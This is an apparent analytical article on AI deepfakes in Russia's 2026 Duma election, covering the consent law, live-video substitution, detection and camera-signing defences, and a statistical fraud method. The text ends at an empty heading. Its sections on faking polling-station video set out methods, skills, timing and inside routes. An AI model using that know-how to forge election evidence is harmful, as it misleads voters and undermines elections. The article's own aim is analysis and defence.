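The Duma passed a law on AI in campaigning on 21 April 2026, and Putin signed it on 2 May. Its central rule requires campaigners to get a person's written consent before using an AI-generated version of that person's image or voice. According to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026), the person must also be an adult Russian citizen. Parties may use AI versions of their own candidates, and candidates may use AI versions of themselves, including in material for a general audience.

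Accounts of the law differ on its scope. www1.ru says it bans AI images and voices of "real, fictional, and deceased people" without their written consent, except when candidates use their own likeness. Business Magazine does not mention fictional or deceased people, and says the exception also covers parties. When the bill was still in committee, a headline in the magazine Profile described it as a ban on AI images of people with an exception for candidates.

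Whether the consent rule covers fictional people has the largest practical effect. Fictional people can't sign a consent form, so a rule that covers them would in effect ban their use, and a party could not put an AI-generated family in its advertisement. If the law protects only real citizens, a party could freely use invented voters, as the Communists tried to do in Chelyabinsk.

The wider reading is probably right. A journalist writing a short summary is more likely to leave a category out than to invent one, and www1.ru was describing the law after Putin had signed it. Business Magazine's wording also supports this reading if taken literally, because allowing AI likenesses only of adult citizens who have agreed beforehand would exclude fictional people. If so, the Duma wrote the appeal court's view of the Chelyabinsk leaflet into law.

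Neither account gives a separate penalty for breaking the rule, but existing law would probably provide one. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to punish people under Article 5.12 of the Code of Administrative Offences for making campaign material, including by computer, with misleading images, sound or video and passing it off as genuine. Ilinykh points out that this could not apply to the Chelyabinsk Communists, who had said from the start that their leaflet was AI-made. The 2026 law requires consent even for a clearly labelled likeness.

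Fines for election offences go up to 500,000 roubles (about $6,000) under administrative law and 700,000 roubles (about $8,300) under criminal law, according to the lawyer Sergei Gladkikh in Sib.fm's *В Новосибирске юрист Гладких рассказал о штрафах до 700 000 рублей* (2026). These maximums cover all election offences, so the fine for breaking the AI rule might be much lower.

### Labels instead of consent

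Lawmakers had also considered requiring labels on AI content. One bill would have allowed AI images of people in Duma campaigns and required a special mark on all AI-generated material. Ilinykh thought the idea was good but the draft was too loose, because a party could have generated images that resembled real people without telling them. The government gave the bill a negative opinion.

A separate bill would have required labels on AI video, including outside elections. The Duma's information committee recommended rejecting it in April. Its deputy chair, Anton Gorelikin, objected that "we would have to label 90% of the entire internet" while scammers would label nothing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026). The full Duma rejected the bill on 10 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026).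 On 8 July it passed a law that gives users the option of labelling AI-made audio and video, RIA Novosti reported.

Gorelikin was right that scammers won't label their fakes, but his objection applies equally to the consent rule that the Duma passed a week later. Both rules mainly bind people who intend to obey them, since someone who won't label a fake won't ask its subject for a signature either.

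In August 2026, one or more Duma members introduced a bill to toughen criminal liability for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes, Vedomosti reported on the 12th. The bill was still a proposal five weeks before the election.

### The law in the campaign

No fine or court case under the new rule appears to have become public before voting began, though there may have been little to punish. On 24 August Vedomosti ran an article on why parties would not use AI on a mass scale in their campaigning, and described AI as having become a tool for fighting opponents. Events in Chelyabinsk would help explain this, since the Communists had been open about using AI there and still lost their leaflet. The new law also added a consent form for almost anyone except a candidate, which people attacking a rival anonymously do not fill in.

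How much the law can do depends on who is using AI and for what. By every account, it allows a candidate to make an avatar of herself. The avatar could address voters in Tatar even if she speaks only Russian. Shomova recounts that an Indian party used lip syncing in a similar way before the 2020 Delhi election, to show the politician Manoj Tiwari speaking a dialect of Hindi. Since the Duma had rejected compulsory labels, no general rule would require the candidate to tell viewers that the video was artificial. If it misled them about something important, the Supreme Court's guidance on misleading material might still apply.

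Her exception covers only her own likeness, though. The Komi video would probably break the 2026 rule, because it showed an AI version of Putin talking to the region's leader. Even Putin's signature might not make it legal. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Выборы в Госдуму — 2026* (2026), a guide to the campaign rules, lists holders of state office among those who may not campaign, and adds that campaign material may not include statements about parties or candidates by anyone on that list.

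An AI-generated endorsement from a dead politician is almost certainly illegal. For example, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, the founder of the nationalist party LDPR, died in 2022, so he can't now consent to an AI version of himself urging people to vote for the party. www1.ru's account of the law explicitly includes the dead, and even under Business Magazine's narrower account, the party would need an adult citizen who had agreed in advance. The only doubtful case is a politician who signed a consent form before dying. Neither account includes a provision for heirs to sign instead.

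The law is weakest against an anonymously posted, forged clip of ballot stuffing, a type of fake that Parlamentskaya Gazeta had predicted. The rule covers campaigning, which Russian law defines as activity meant to make people vote for or against a party or candidate. This includes creating a negative attitude towards a party, so a clip of a poll worker stuffing ballots for United Russia might qualify. A clip that shows only fraud, without identifying a party, would be harder to count as campaigning.

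If the woman in the clip is a real poll worker, the forger needed her consent and didn't have it. If a diffusion model generated her, the clip breaks the consent rule only under the wider reading. Even if the clip breaks the rule, the authorities would have to find the forger, who may be abroad. The ordinary campaign rules work because parties submit copies of their material to an election commission, together with the written consent of anyone they quote, which an anonymous Telegram account doesn't do. The AI rule doesn't apply to staged footage.

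## 17 September: the warning about live broadcasts

Pamfilova gave the warning around midday on 17 September, in a report on Russia's readiness for the vote that the commission streamed on its website. According to *«Мы во всеоружии»* (2026), a summary by the Bashkortostan news agency Bashinform, she also covered many other topics, including 333 polling stations abroad, ten voting points near the borders with Poland and the Baltic states, and a trial of online voting by satellite in the far north.

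Parlamentskaya Gazeta printed the fullest version of the remark. Pamfilova said that fakery was reaching "a completely new level", because people could now "simply replace the picture online". After an "unauthorised intrusion", she said, AI would show a person at a polling station doing something completely different from what they were actually doing. "Online" here means in real time, so she was describing changes made to the picture in a video stream during the broadcast.

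AI alone can't change what a viewer sees on the commission's portal. Someone first has to break into the camera, the network or the portal itself, and Pamfilova didn't say which she meant.

News outlets reported the remark with different degrees of alarm. RT's *Памфилова предупредила о новом уровне дипфейков на выборах* (2026) said deepfakes might reach a new level at this election, and Lenta.ru's headline was about the likelihood of live deepfakes. Vesti went furthest, with a headline about how swindlers replace broadcasts from polling stations, as though they were already doing it. Pamfilova's quoted words support only a claim about what the technology can do.

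### What she left out

Pamfilova's "new level" was a comparison with the altered images and video from earlier elections. The reports of her speech give no examples of these and don't describe any of them as live, so live substitution seems to have been new even by her own account.

She does not name a polling station where it had happened, a suspect, or a technical finding, such as two differing recordings of the same minute, in any of the reports. An official may have good reason to keep quiet about a weakness in a system that goes into use the next morning, but an example from 2021 or 2024 would probably not have helped an attacker, and it would have let people judge the claim. Election officials in St Petersburg said they had met no real deepfakes during the campaign, according to Piter.tv's *В Петербурге создали дипфейк с Максимом Мейксиным для демонстрации рисков ИИ* (2026).

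She did say that the day before the speech, the commission had foiled an attempt to discredit the preparations for online voting and GAS Vybory, the state's computer system for elections. *Памфилова заявила о готовности избиркомов к выборам в условиях информационной войны* (2026), in the online newspaper Vek, quotes her as calling it a big act of "cyberaggression" meant to compromise the systems in public view. She may have meant an attempted break-in or a plan to publish claims that the systems were insecure. Neither Vek nor Bashinform connects the attack with the cameras.

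Pamfilova had said earlier that attacks on the electoral system were increasing as the vote approached, and that they included the shelling of election commissions' premises. The defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, reported this in *Памфилова предупредила об ИИ-фейках на выборах в Госдуму* (2026). In September 2025 she had said that Russia's enemies were attacking the commission's web resources to find weaknesses they could use a year later, according to TASS's *Russia's enemies 'probing vulnerabilities' ahead of parliamentary polls in 2026*.

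Even so, she said the electoral system and the election commissions were ready, which Bashinform reported as 100% readiness. Such assurances are routine; Interfax's *Russian electoral system ready for elections* (2025) reported that she called the system "fully prepared" on 11 September 2025, the day before that year's regional voting began.

The warning and the assurance are consistent only if the system could prevent or detect the substitution of live video, and the reports of the speech don't mention any way of doing so. Pamfilova said that three-day voting provided extra security, but if anything it makes a video stream less secure, since an intruder has three days to get in instead of one.

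### Four ways to fake polling-station video

Live substitution is the hardest of four ways to produce false footage of a vote. The skill and time estimates below are rough.

| Method | What the forger needs access to | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptioning old footage | A clip from another election or country | Almost none | Minutes |
| Staging a scene | A room, props and people willing to act | Basic filming, and knowledge of what real ballots look like | Hours or days |
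| Generating or editing a clip | An AI video tool, and perhaps a picture of the real room | Low for a rough clip, higher for a convincing one | Minutes to a day |
| Live substitution | A point on the path between the camera and the viewer | High, in both computer intrusion and video | Probably weeks of preparation, then every frame in real time |

Recaptioning is especially easy in Russia because so many real videos of fraud appeared online after earlier elections. Someone could post one of them years later with the caption "Bryansk, this morning". As with staged footage, detection software would not help, but a search for the original could expose the false caption.

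A forger who recaptions, stages or generates a clip can post the file on Telegram. Live substitution instead sends the false picture through the official channel, which viewers have good reason to trust. A forger could have reached a huge audience this way while the public site existed, but in 2026 ordinary voters couldn't open the stream.

To reach the public, someone would therefore have to record the altered stream and post the recording. Most people would then see an ordinary clip, no more convincing than one generated by a diffusion model on a laptop. The extra work would gain the forger only witnesses, such as a party lawyer who could honestly say she had watched the scene on the commission's own portal. Such testimony might help a lot in a dispute, but it's a small gain for a very difficult operation.

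### The torn ballots of Bucks County

A fake video from the 2024 US presidential campaign shows how little it takes to forge evidence of election fraud. On 24 October, 12 days before the election, a clip spread on the social network X in which someone opened postal ballots that appeared to come from Bucks County, in the swing state of Pennsylvania, tore up those marked for Donald Trump and kept those for Kamala Harris.

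The county's board of elections said the same day that the video was fake, because the envelope and other materials shown in it were not the county's. A day later the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that Russian actors had made and spread the video. They cited information available to the intelligence agencies and earlier Russian activity, but did not publish the evidence. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, also linked the video to a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516. On 1 November the same agencies attributed to Russian actors a second video, in which a man claimed to be a Haitian immigrant who had voted several times in Georgia.

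The Bucks County video could be made with printed paper, a table and a camera, without breaking into any election system. The US agencies attributed it to Russians, but it was the same kind of fake that Parlamentskaya Gazeta expected from Russia's opponents in 2026, a false video of a voting violation.

The county could respond within hours because the forgers had named a real place, and officials there knew what their own envelopes looked like. A Russian election commission could rebut a fake even more strongly if it named a polling station with a camera, because the commission could publish its own recording of the same minute. A forger can avoid this by leaving out the station number. That omission should make viewers trust the clip less, since an honest witness usually has no reason to hide the location except fear of being identified.

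### Forty milliseconds for each frame

Live substitution requires control of a point on the stream's path, a model that can alter the picture fast enough, and a false picture that matches every other record of the same room. Speed is the easiest of these to quantify.

At 25 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, and the software has to process each one in that time. Suppose it takes 4 milliseconds to unpack the compressed video, 8 to find the person in the frame and 6 to compress the altered picture again. That leaves 22 milliseconds to redraw the person. If redrawing takes 50 milliseconds, the software falls further behind with each frame, and the picture soon freezes or starts to skip.

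The software can spend more than 40 milliseconds on each frame of a 25-frame-a-second stream, because it can work on several frames at once. If five processors work on different frames and each takes 200 milliseconds per frame, together they still finish 25 frames a second. The stream then runs a fifth of a second late, which a viewer is unlikely to notice, since internet video often arrives a second or more late. But the processors can't work completely independently, because each altered frame has to match the one before it or the person will flicker.

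Diffusion models used to be far too slow to generate live video. A typical model removes noise in dozens of steps and works on a whole clip at once, so no frame is ready until the clip is finished. Over the past few years researchers have trained models that need only a few steps and produce video in order, a frame or a small group of frames at a time.

By the end of 2025 the fastest systems could produce video as quickly as a camera records it. In July 2025 the company Decart released MirageLSD, which transforms live video at 24 frames a second, and said it took less than 40 milliseconds to respond. StreamDiffusionV2, a research system published that November, produced about 58 frames a second with a model of 14 billion parameters. It needed four Nvidia H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors, but anyone can rent them by the hour. Both systems worked at well below high-definition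 resolution, but polling-station video doesn't need to be high-definition. A forger in September 2026 would almost certainly have had faster tools.

Pamfilova was therefore right that software can replace a picture in real time, but the demonstrations don't quite match the scene she described. MirageLSD is best known for restyling the whole picture, for example by turning a person waving a stick in a living room into a knight with a sword. In that use, it doesn't matter if the background changes too. Someone forging polling station video would need to keep nearly everything exactly the same, including the clock on the wall and the people walking past, while making one person appear to do something specific that she isn't doing. This is harder, and a high frame rate doesn't show that a system can do it.

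### Keeping the picture consistent

A short fake can also require editing the rest of the broadcast. A scene of someone pushing ballots into a box might last only 30 seconds, or 750 frames. But many Russian ballot boxes are see-through, so the pile has to stay higher after the false ballots go in, or viewers will see it suddenly shrink.

If the scene takes place at 10 a.m. and voting ends at 8 p.m., the software has to alter another 900,000 frames from each camera that covers the box. Even with only one visible mistake per 100,000 frames, it would make about nine per camera. The forger could avoid this problem by choosing a box that is hard to see on camera, or by making the feed fail after the scene, but a failure straight after apparent fraud would attract attention.

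The false picture also has to agree with other evidence:

- The polling stations in Rostelecom's descriptions had two cameras each. If both can see the ballot box, the forger has to alter both streams so that the same arm moves at the same moment from two angles.
- An intruder who changes the video on the network leaves the true version on the memory card in each camera.
- Poll workers and observers were in the room. If the stream shows a crowd around the box when there was none, a phone call to someone at the station would expose it.
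- Officials count both the ballots they hand out and the ballots they find in the box. A fake video of someone adding 200 ballots doesn't put any extra ballots in the box.

Each of these checks depends on people who have access to the evidence and are willing to report what they find. Observers from a party with 100,000 people in polling stations could check a suspicious scene quickly, but the public would have to trust their account or the commission's.

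For these reasons, live substitution is a poor way to fake fraud, but it could also hide real fraud. Pamfilova's description covers both uses, because a person stuffing ballots could appear on screen to be sorting papers. Hiding fraud is easier in one respect, since nobody calls the station to ask about a quiet room. It may not even require AI. An intruder could replay an earlier recording of the same room, although the daylight in the windows might give it away.

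### Who could do it

Pamfilova seems to have had an outside hacker in mind, since only an outsider would need an "unauthorised intrusion" to reach the stream. It is plausible that someone would break into an election system to show the public a false picture. In May 2014, Ukrainian officials said they had removed malware from their election commission's computers shortly before results were due. It would have shown the nationalist Dmytro Yarosh winning the presidential election with 37% of the vote, though he received less than 1%. Russia's Channel One reported the same false figures that evening. But those hackers only had to display one still picture on a public website, not alter moving video of a real room.

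A hacker in 2026 would also have had trouble reaching viewers. If the 2021 viewing limits still applied and a party's federal headquarters chose its 20 stations at random, it had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of watching any particular station at a given moment. Even with all the party's branches and candidates watching too, the chance was at most about 1 in 36. The hacker would have had to know which stations people were watching, or tell someone where to look. Observers could review the scene later, but by then the commission could compare it with the memory card.

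An **insider at Rostelecom**, which handled the video from camera to archive, would find this much easier. Someone with enough authority there might be able to change both the live picture and the archive, so comparing the two would not reveal the change. No public evidence suggests that anyone at Rostelecom did this or planned to.

It's also hard to see why an insider would alter the video with AI. An insider who wanted to fake fraud would be working against his employer, a state company, and one who wanted to hide real fraud could more simply disconnect a camera for 20 minutes or point it slightly away from the ballot box. Both happen by accident, so neither would be proof of fraud. Altering the video would create evidence of a crime that anyone with the memory card might find.

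The third possibility is a **viewer who alters a copy**. A person with access to the portal could record the screen, edit the recording and post it as what the camera showed. This doesn't interfere with the stream, and the forger can spend a week on 30 seconds of video and discard every attempt that looks wrong. Someone without access could generate a video of a room as seen from a ceiling camera, with a date and time in the corner.

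An altered copy of a broadcast and a recording of an altered stream look the same on Telegram, but they call for different responses. If someone altered the stream, the commission needs to find out how the intruder got in, but if someone altered a copy, the cameras and the portal worked properly and the commission only needs to publish the original. An official who blames live substitution for a clip should therefore be able to show that the official stream carried the false picture. Without that evidence, and assuming the clip is fake, an altered or generated copy is a far more likely explanation.

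### How to protect a stream

The strongest defence starts with the camera signing its own video. The camera's software divides the video into short segments and calculates a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same segment gets the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. The camera then signs the hash with a secret key stored in its hardware. A viewer's software uses the matching public key to check that this camera signed the segment.

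Suppose an intruder on the network changes a segment so that a poll worker appears to stuff the ballot box. The altered segment has a new hash, which doesn't match the signed one. The intruder can't sign the new hash without the camera's secret key, so the viewer's software shows a warning. If each signature also covers the previous segment's hash, the intruder can't remove or reorder segments undetected, or pass off an old recording as today's video. The Swedish company Axis already sells surveillance cameras that sign their video.

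Encryption gives weaker protection against this kind of forgery than a camera's signature does. Rostelecom said its video travelled through protected channels, which should stop an outsider from reading or changing it on the way. But a server at the end of a channel usually has to decrypt the video to store it or show it to viewers, and an intruder on that server or an employee who runs it can then alter the picture. A camera's signature still works at that point because it stays with the video until it reaches the viewer.

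Hashes are also useful for stored recordings. At the end of voting, the commission could publish the hash of every recorded hour. If a court or a party later received the file for 3 p.m. on Saturday, it could calculate the file's hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that nobody had changed the file since publication. The camera should calculate the original hash, because if someone altered the video before it reached the archive, a hash calculated there would match the altered version.

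Publishing hashes would take little storage. About 43,000 sites with two cameras each, recording for 72 hours, would produce roughly 6.2 million hourly files. At 32 bytes per hash, the complete list would take up about 200 megabytes. It would also avoid the security objection to public broadcasts. Nobody can reconstruct a picture of a school hall from a hash, so Ukraine could not use the list to find out who was in the building.

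Comparing the portal's video with the memory card is more direct, but the card is much less useful if the intruder has taken over the camera, because both copies might then be false. The card also helps outsiders only if someone independent is present when officials remove it, because otherwise the people suspected of fraud may hold the evidence.

Content provenance standards extend the same idea to clips that people share. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A compatible camera attaches signed data identifying the device, and editing software can add a signed record of later changes. If the commission's portal could export clips with this signed data, a party observer who found real ballot stuffing could post 30 seconds of it, and anyone could confirm that it came from the polling station's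 camera.

Provenance data is easily lost. Many social networks strip it when users upload a file, and a phone that films a computer screen doesn't copy it, so a clip without the data may still be genuine. A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real. If the people who made the Bucks County video had used a signing camera, it would have signed their staged footage correctly.

Of these protections, Rostelecom's accounts of its work in Tyumen and Sverdlovsk confirm only the second copy on the memory card and the protected channels. The cameras may also have signed their video, since a security agency could require this without announcing it. But the signatures would protect only officials unless the commission published the cameras' public keys and let observers export signed clips, so that others could check them. Pamfilova could have announced either measure in the same speech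 without helping an intruder, because a public key is safe to publish.

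## 18 to 20 September: the Kanye West video and the fakes reported during voting

On Saturday 19 September, the second day of voting, Pamfilova held a briefing on the progress of the election and played an AI-generated video. It shows Kanye West, an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus coming to a Russian polling station to vote. Lenta.ru reported that the Joker from the Batman films also appears.

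She said making deepfakes with AI "really is a danger and a threat" and called the clip "pure virtual *lazha*", a slang word for something bogus. Life.ru's *Канье Уэст, инопланетянин и бегемот* (2026) also quotes her as saying it was useful to see what the human mind had achieved, since it was digging itself "the deepest pit". According to Vesti, she hoped that humanity would come to its senses in time and not collapse.

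The remark about the pit is more about AI in general than the election. RT quoted a more specific statement from the briefing, that the danger of AI-generated deepfakes was "very high". Pamfilova doesn't seem to have said whether she meant that deepfakes were likely to appear or that they would do a lot of harm if they did. She also announced that the authorities had opened 22 criminal cases connected with the elections, but RT doesn't link any of them to deepfakes.

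None of the quoted remarks repeats Pamfilova's claim, made two days earlier, that an intruder could replace a live picture. The news sites linked the West video to that claim themselves. Life.ru ended its article on the video with a reminder of her warning about live broadcasts, so a reader could easily think the clip illustrated it.

### Who made the West video

Nobody has publicly said who made the video or whether it had circulated online before the briefing. Life.ru, Lenta.ru and Vesti all say Pamfilova showed it as an example of what AI can do, but they don't explain why it was made.

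What the video is evidence of depends on who made it and why. If the commission or a contractor made it for the briefing, it is a teaching aid. If someone made it as a joke and other people shared it, it shows that harmless AI clips about the election were circulating. It would be an example of the threat Pamfilova described only if its maker meant to deceive voters, which is unlikely because the video includes a hippopotamus.

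A very similar video had appeared a few days earlier on the Telegram channel Voyna s Feykami ("War on Fakes"). Meduza's *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott’s ‘Alien’* (2026) describes the clip, in which DiCaprio, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and the alien stuff a ballot box while a voice-over warns that videos of election violations may be AI-generated. The accompanying post told readers to rely "only on official sources" for election information. The video had more than 100,000 views by the evening of 16 September.

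The channel telling voters to doubt videos of fraud belongs to Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow authorities set up in 2019. Dialog is closely linked to Dialog Regions, the source of the deepfake counts for 2023–2025. In 2023 the independent outlets Meduza, iStories and The Bell reported that Sergei Kiriyenko oversees Dialog for the Kremlin. In Pertsev's account, Kiriyenko also set the targets for turnout and for United Russia's vote.

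Meduza says Dialog's staff fabricated stories about Ukraine, and that Voyna s Feykami blamed Ukrainian air defences for an explosion in Dnipro that killed 46 people, when a Russian missile had caused it. The 2023 investigation found internal guidelines for staff who had no grounds for refuting a story. One suggestion was to point out that the report contained no photos or videos.

Dialog may have made the West video too, though there is no direct evidence of a link. Both clips put a celebrity and an alien in a polling station, and they appeared within days of each other. But the idea is not very original, and someone at the commission could have copied it from a video with 100,000 views.

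### The St Petersburg clip

On the same day, Pamfilova described a "joke deepfake" featuring Maxim Meiksin, the chairman of the St Petersburg election commission. She said his commission had made it to show the potential for manipulation. In the video, Meiksin meets digital doubles of himself, from a teenager to a pensioner.

This was almost certainly a different video from the one with Kanye West. Life.ru treats them as two videos, and no report places West and Meiksin in the same one. The timing also fits two separate appearances. Moskva 24, a Moscow television channel, had reported the West video by 12:09, almost three hours before the first reports of Pamfilova's afternoon remarks on deepfakes.

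| Clip | Who appears | What they do | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCaprio (online by 16 September) | Leonardo DiCaprio, Cristiano Ronaldo, the creature from *Alien* | Stuff a ballot box | Dialog's Telegram channel posted it |
| West (shown on 19 September) | Kanye West, an alien, the Joker, a pensioner with a hippopotamus | Come to vote | Unknown |
| Meiksin (described on 19 September) | Maxim Meiksin and his digital doubles | Meet at a polling station | The St Petersburg commission, according to Pamfilova |

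Even the origin of the Meiksin clip is slightly unclear. Piter.tv reports that Meiksin said he liked the video but denied any part in making it. The simplest explanation is that his staff made it without him, which would fit what Pamfilova said. The consent rule in the May 2026 law probably didn't apply to this clip or the West video, since neither seems to have campaigned for or against anyone.

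Meiksin had also said that his commission planned to use special software to check whether a suspicious video was original or AI-generated. Such software could be useful, but it misses some AI clips and flags some genuine ones. For example, if 80 of 100 suspicious clips were genuine and 20 were AI-generated, software that caught 90% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones would flag 18 fakes and 8 real recordings. Almost a third of the flagged clips would be real. The software would also miss staged footage and old clips with new captions.

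### What an absurd clip can show

The West video shows that a current AI model can put a recognisable person in a room that looks like a polling station. Nobody has said which tool the maker used or how many attempts it needed, so it is unclear how much work the video took. Life.ru illustrated its article on the video with a picture that its own staff had made with ChatGPT, and labelled it as AI-generated. The article appeared at 12:24, about an hour after RT's first report from the briefing, so the picture evidently took little effort, though a still is easier to make than a video.

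Nobody would believe the West video, because it has a hippopotamus in it, so it isn't evidence that deepfakes deceive voters. Researchers could test whether fake clips of ballot stuffing do by showing people 20 real clips and 20 generated ones, all seen from the height of a ceiling camera, and asking which are which. Someone who guessed would get about half of them right, so if viewers did little better than that, Pamfilova would have strong evidence that fakes of this kind can mislead people.

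The video is also not evidence about live substitution, because its maker could prepare the file in advance and throw away any version that looked wrong. Playing it at a briefing required no intrusion into the video system.

A convincing fake of ballot stuffing would show an ordinary woman whom nobody outside her town could identify, since a celebrity like West would give it away. The Meiksin clip is closer to a realistic threat, because a forger could show Meiksin announcing that voting has moved or stopped. A fake evacuation announcement attributed to the mayor of Belgorod worked in much the same way in 2025.

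The West clip is too absurd for anyone to pass off as real, which is a good argument for making official examples this way. If the commission had released a realistic video of ballot stuffing, someone could have cut off the label and posted the commission's own fake as real.

But absurd examples may teach people to look for the wrong things. The DiCaprio in the Dialog video has six fingers, a mistake AI image generators were notorious for a few years ago. Newer models make it much less often. Viewers who have learned to look for extra fingers or aliens may be more inclined to trust a fake that has neither.

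The commission could have given a more useful demonstration by filming a minute of real video with volunteers on a polling-station camera before the vote. It could have shown this next to an altered version in which one of the volunteers stuffs the ballot box, with a large label across both. It could then have explained how an observer would tell them apart, for instance by comparing the portal's video with the copy on the camera's memory card. This would have illustrated the warning of 17 September and told people what protected them against faked video.

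### The deepfakes "already" in circulation

That afternoon Pamfilova said that various kinds of deepfakes were spreading at the elections and that their number would grow, according to a one-sentence news flash RIA Novosti published at 14:58. Vesti reported the same claim an hour later in its article on the Meiksin clip. Neither report gives an example.

The claim is plausible but not very informative. Dialog Regions counted 288 deepfakes in the last three months of 2025, or about three a day. At that rate, nine or ten new ones would appear in any three days, whether or not Russia was holding an election. Pamfilova's statement could be true even if most of the deepfakes she had in mind concerned the war, or if they included openly artificial clips like the ones with DiCaprio and West.

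The St Petersburg commission had said that it encountered no real deepfakes during the campaign. This doesn't contradict Pamfilova, because the deepfakes could have been about other regions. But St Petersburg is Russia's second-largest city and was electing its own assembly at the same time, so it would have been an obvious target. Its commission was also interested enough in deepfakes to make a video about them. If they had been a large problem at this election, it would be a little surprising for officials there not to have seen any.

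Naming examples would also have helped voters, because a voter who heard only that "various deepfakes" were spreading could not tell whether the clip on her phone was one of them. Bucks County identified a specific fake in 2024 when it rebutted the video of the torn ballots.

Her forecast that the number would grow was as safe as the similar one that Budarina, the commission's secretary, had made in November 2025.

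### Forged papers and cyberattacks

Officials announced several other threats that week, and they did not show that AI played a part in any of them.

Two of the reported fakes involved forged documents. Letters ordered election commissions to stop their preparations, and decrees told men to vote at military enlistment offices. On the first day of voting, Vesti ran a headline about a fake call to vote at enlistment offices spreading online. A forger could have made either kind of document without AI, using a word processor and a letterhead and signature copied from a real one. AI might have made the official style easier to imitate, especially for a forger whose Russian was weak.

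The forged decree was cleverly chosen because Russia is at war and many men of fighting age would rather stay at home than walk into an enlistment office. Even someone who only half believed it might have decided not to vote. The letters had a smaller audience, but a local commission that obeyed one could have left a whole polling station unprepared. They would have worked only on officials who didn't check, since a phone call to the commission above them would have exposed the forgery.

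The other threat was to remote electronic voting. Late on the morning of 19 September, Moskva 24 reported in a headline that Moscow's online voting system was working normally despite attempted attacks. By mid-afternoon, Vesti was reporting Pamfilova's statement that defenders were repelling a powerful, ongoing cyberattack on the platform. Her description was more dramatic than the morning headline, though the attack itself may not have changed.

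The attackers may have used AI, but neither outlet mentions it. They also don't say what kind of attack it was, which matters more. In the simplest kind, attackers send a site so many requests that real voters can't get through. This can delay voting, but it doesn't change any votes. An attacker who broke into the platform might be able to change votes or learn how people had voted. "Powerful" suggests a flood of requests, since people usually describe floods by their size, but that is a guess.

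The attack on the voting platform is also not evidence of an attack on the cameras, because flooding the platform with requests doesn't help anyone replace the footage from a polling station. However, the attack makes it more plausible that hostile hackers were looking for weaknesses elsewhere in the election's computer systems, as Pamfilova had been saying for a year.

For Moscow, a successful attack on the platform could have been much more serious than a deepfake. If the city no longer uses paper ballots, as Ternovoy says, a long failure might have left people unable to vote at home or in person.

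## After the vote: what the evidence of fraud rested on

On 25 September, five days after voting ended, the commission confirmed that United Russia had won 349 of the 450 seats, up from 324 in 2021. The party took 140 seats from its list and 209 of the 225 districts, RIA Novosti reported. Turnout was 59.80%, or 67,448,094 voters, according to Govorit Moskva. The five parties that cleared the 5% threshold were the same as in 2021:

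| Party | Share of the list vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 57.96% | 349 |
| Communist Party | 13.67% | 37 |
| LDPR | 8.96% | 23 |
| New People | 7.91% | 19 |
| A Just Russia | 5.1% | 17 |

The seat counts are final. The vote shares come from Meduza's *‘One phone call, and they rewrote the number’* (2026) and date from the evening of 21 September, when the commission had processed 97.37% of polling stations. Four independents and the leader of Rodina, a small party, won the other five seats.

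### The commission's count of violations

Pamfilova said that the vote had strictly followed the law and that there had been a minimal number of violations, as the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. She and the commission gave several figures to support this:

- Officials recorded two cases of ballot stuffing in the whole country, one in Crimea and one in the Volga republic of Mari El. The Moscow Times' Russian service quoted Pamfilova as saying that in such an open system, everything secret comes out at once.
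- Officials invalidated 36,850 ballots at 20 polling stations in 12 regions, according to Vedomosti.
- The commission received 6,598 complaints and other messages, a quarter of the 2021 number. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that 88% of them contained no information about a possible violation.
- By the afternoon of the last day of voting, officials had not confirmed a single complaint about observers' rights, according to RIA Novosti.

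The figures of two and twenty stations don't necessarily conflict, because officials can invalidate ballots for reasons other than stuffing, such as someone pouring dye into the box, as happened in 2024.

The fall in complaints is weak evidence of a cleaner election. Golos had prepared many of the formal complaints in earlier years, and it closed in 2025. Pamfilova said that the commission's preventive work had reduced complaints about people being forced to vote, but people whose bosses order them to vote have an obvious reason not to complain. Meduza reported that teachers in Yakutsk had to tell their superiors every two hours which of their pupils' parents had voted.

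The claim that fraud produced a large part of United Russia's national vote comes from statistics. The complaints concerned particular polling stations, so even if all of them had been justified, they would not by themselves have shown fraud on that scale.

### The Shpilkin method

Sergei Shpilkin, a physicist, began analysing Russian election results in 2007. He built on the work of John Brady Kiesling, an American diplomat who first studied how the split of votes between candidates varied with turnout. Meduza reported that police searched Shpilkin's home in 2022, after he had left Russia.

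The Shpilkin method assumes that if the count is honest, a party's share shouldn't depend on how many people turned out. Stuffing breaks this pattern because it adds voters and votes for one party at the same time. An analyst then works as follows:

1. Collect the official results of every polling station.
2. Plot each station as a dot, with turnout on the horizontal axis and the leading party's share on the vertical axis. Honest stations form a round cloud. Stuffed ones form a "comet tail" that stretches up and to the right.
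3. Choose a range of turnout in which the leading party's share doesn't yet rise with turnout, and calculate the ratio of its votes to everyone else's there.
4. At each of the other stations, multiply the votes for all other parties by this ratio. This gives the number of votes the leading party should have received.
5. Subtract that number from the official one, and add up the differences.

At a hypothetical polling station with 1,000 registered voters, 400 people vote and 140 of them choose the leading party. Turnout is 40% and the party's share is 35%. A poll worker then adds 200 ballots for that party, which now has 340 votes out of 600. Turnout rises to 60% and the party's share to 56.7%.

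The analyst sees only the false result, but its count of 260 votes for the other parties is still correct. At honest stations, the leading party gets 35 votes for every 65 for the others, so 260 votes for the others imply 140 for the leading party. The tally sheet shows 340, and the extra 200 are the false ballots.

The estimate of a party's real share comes entirely from the third step. When an outlet reports that United Russia "really" won 35%, it means that the party won 35% at the stations that look honest, and it assumes that voters elsewhere would have split the same way.

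### The estimates for 2026

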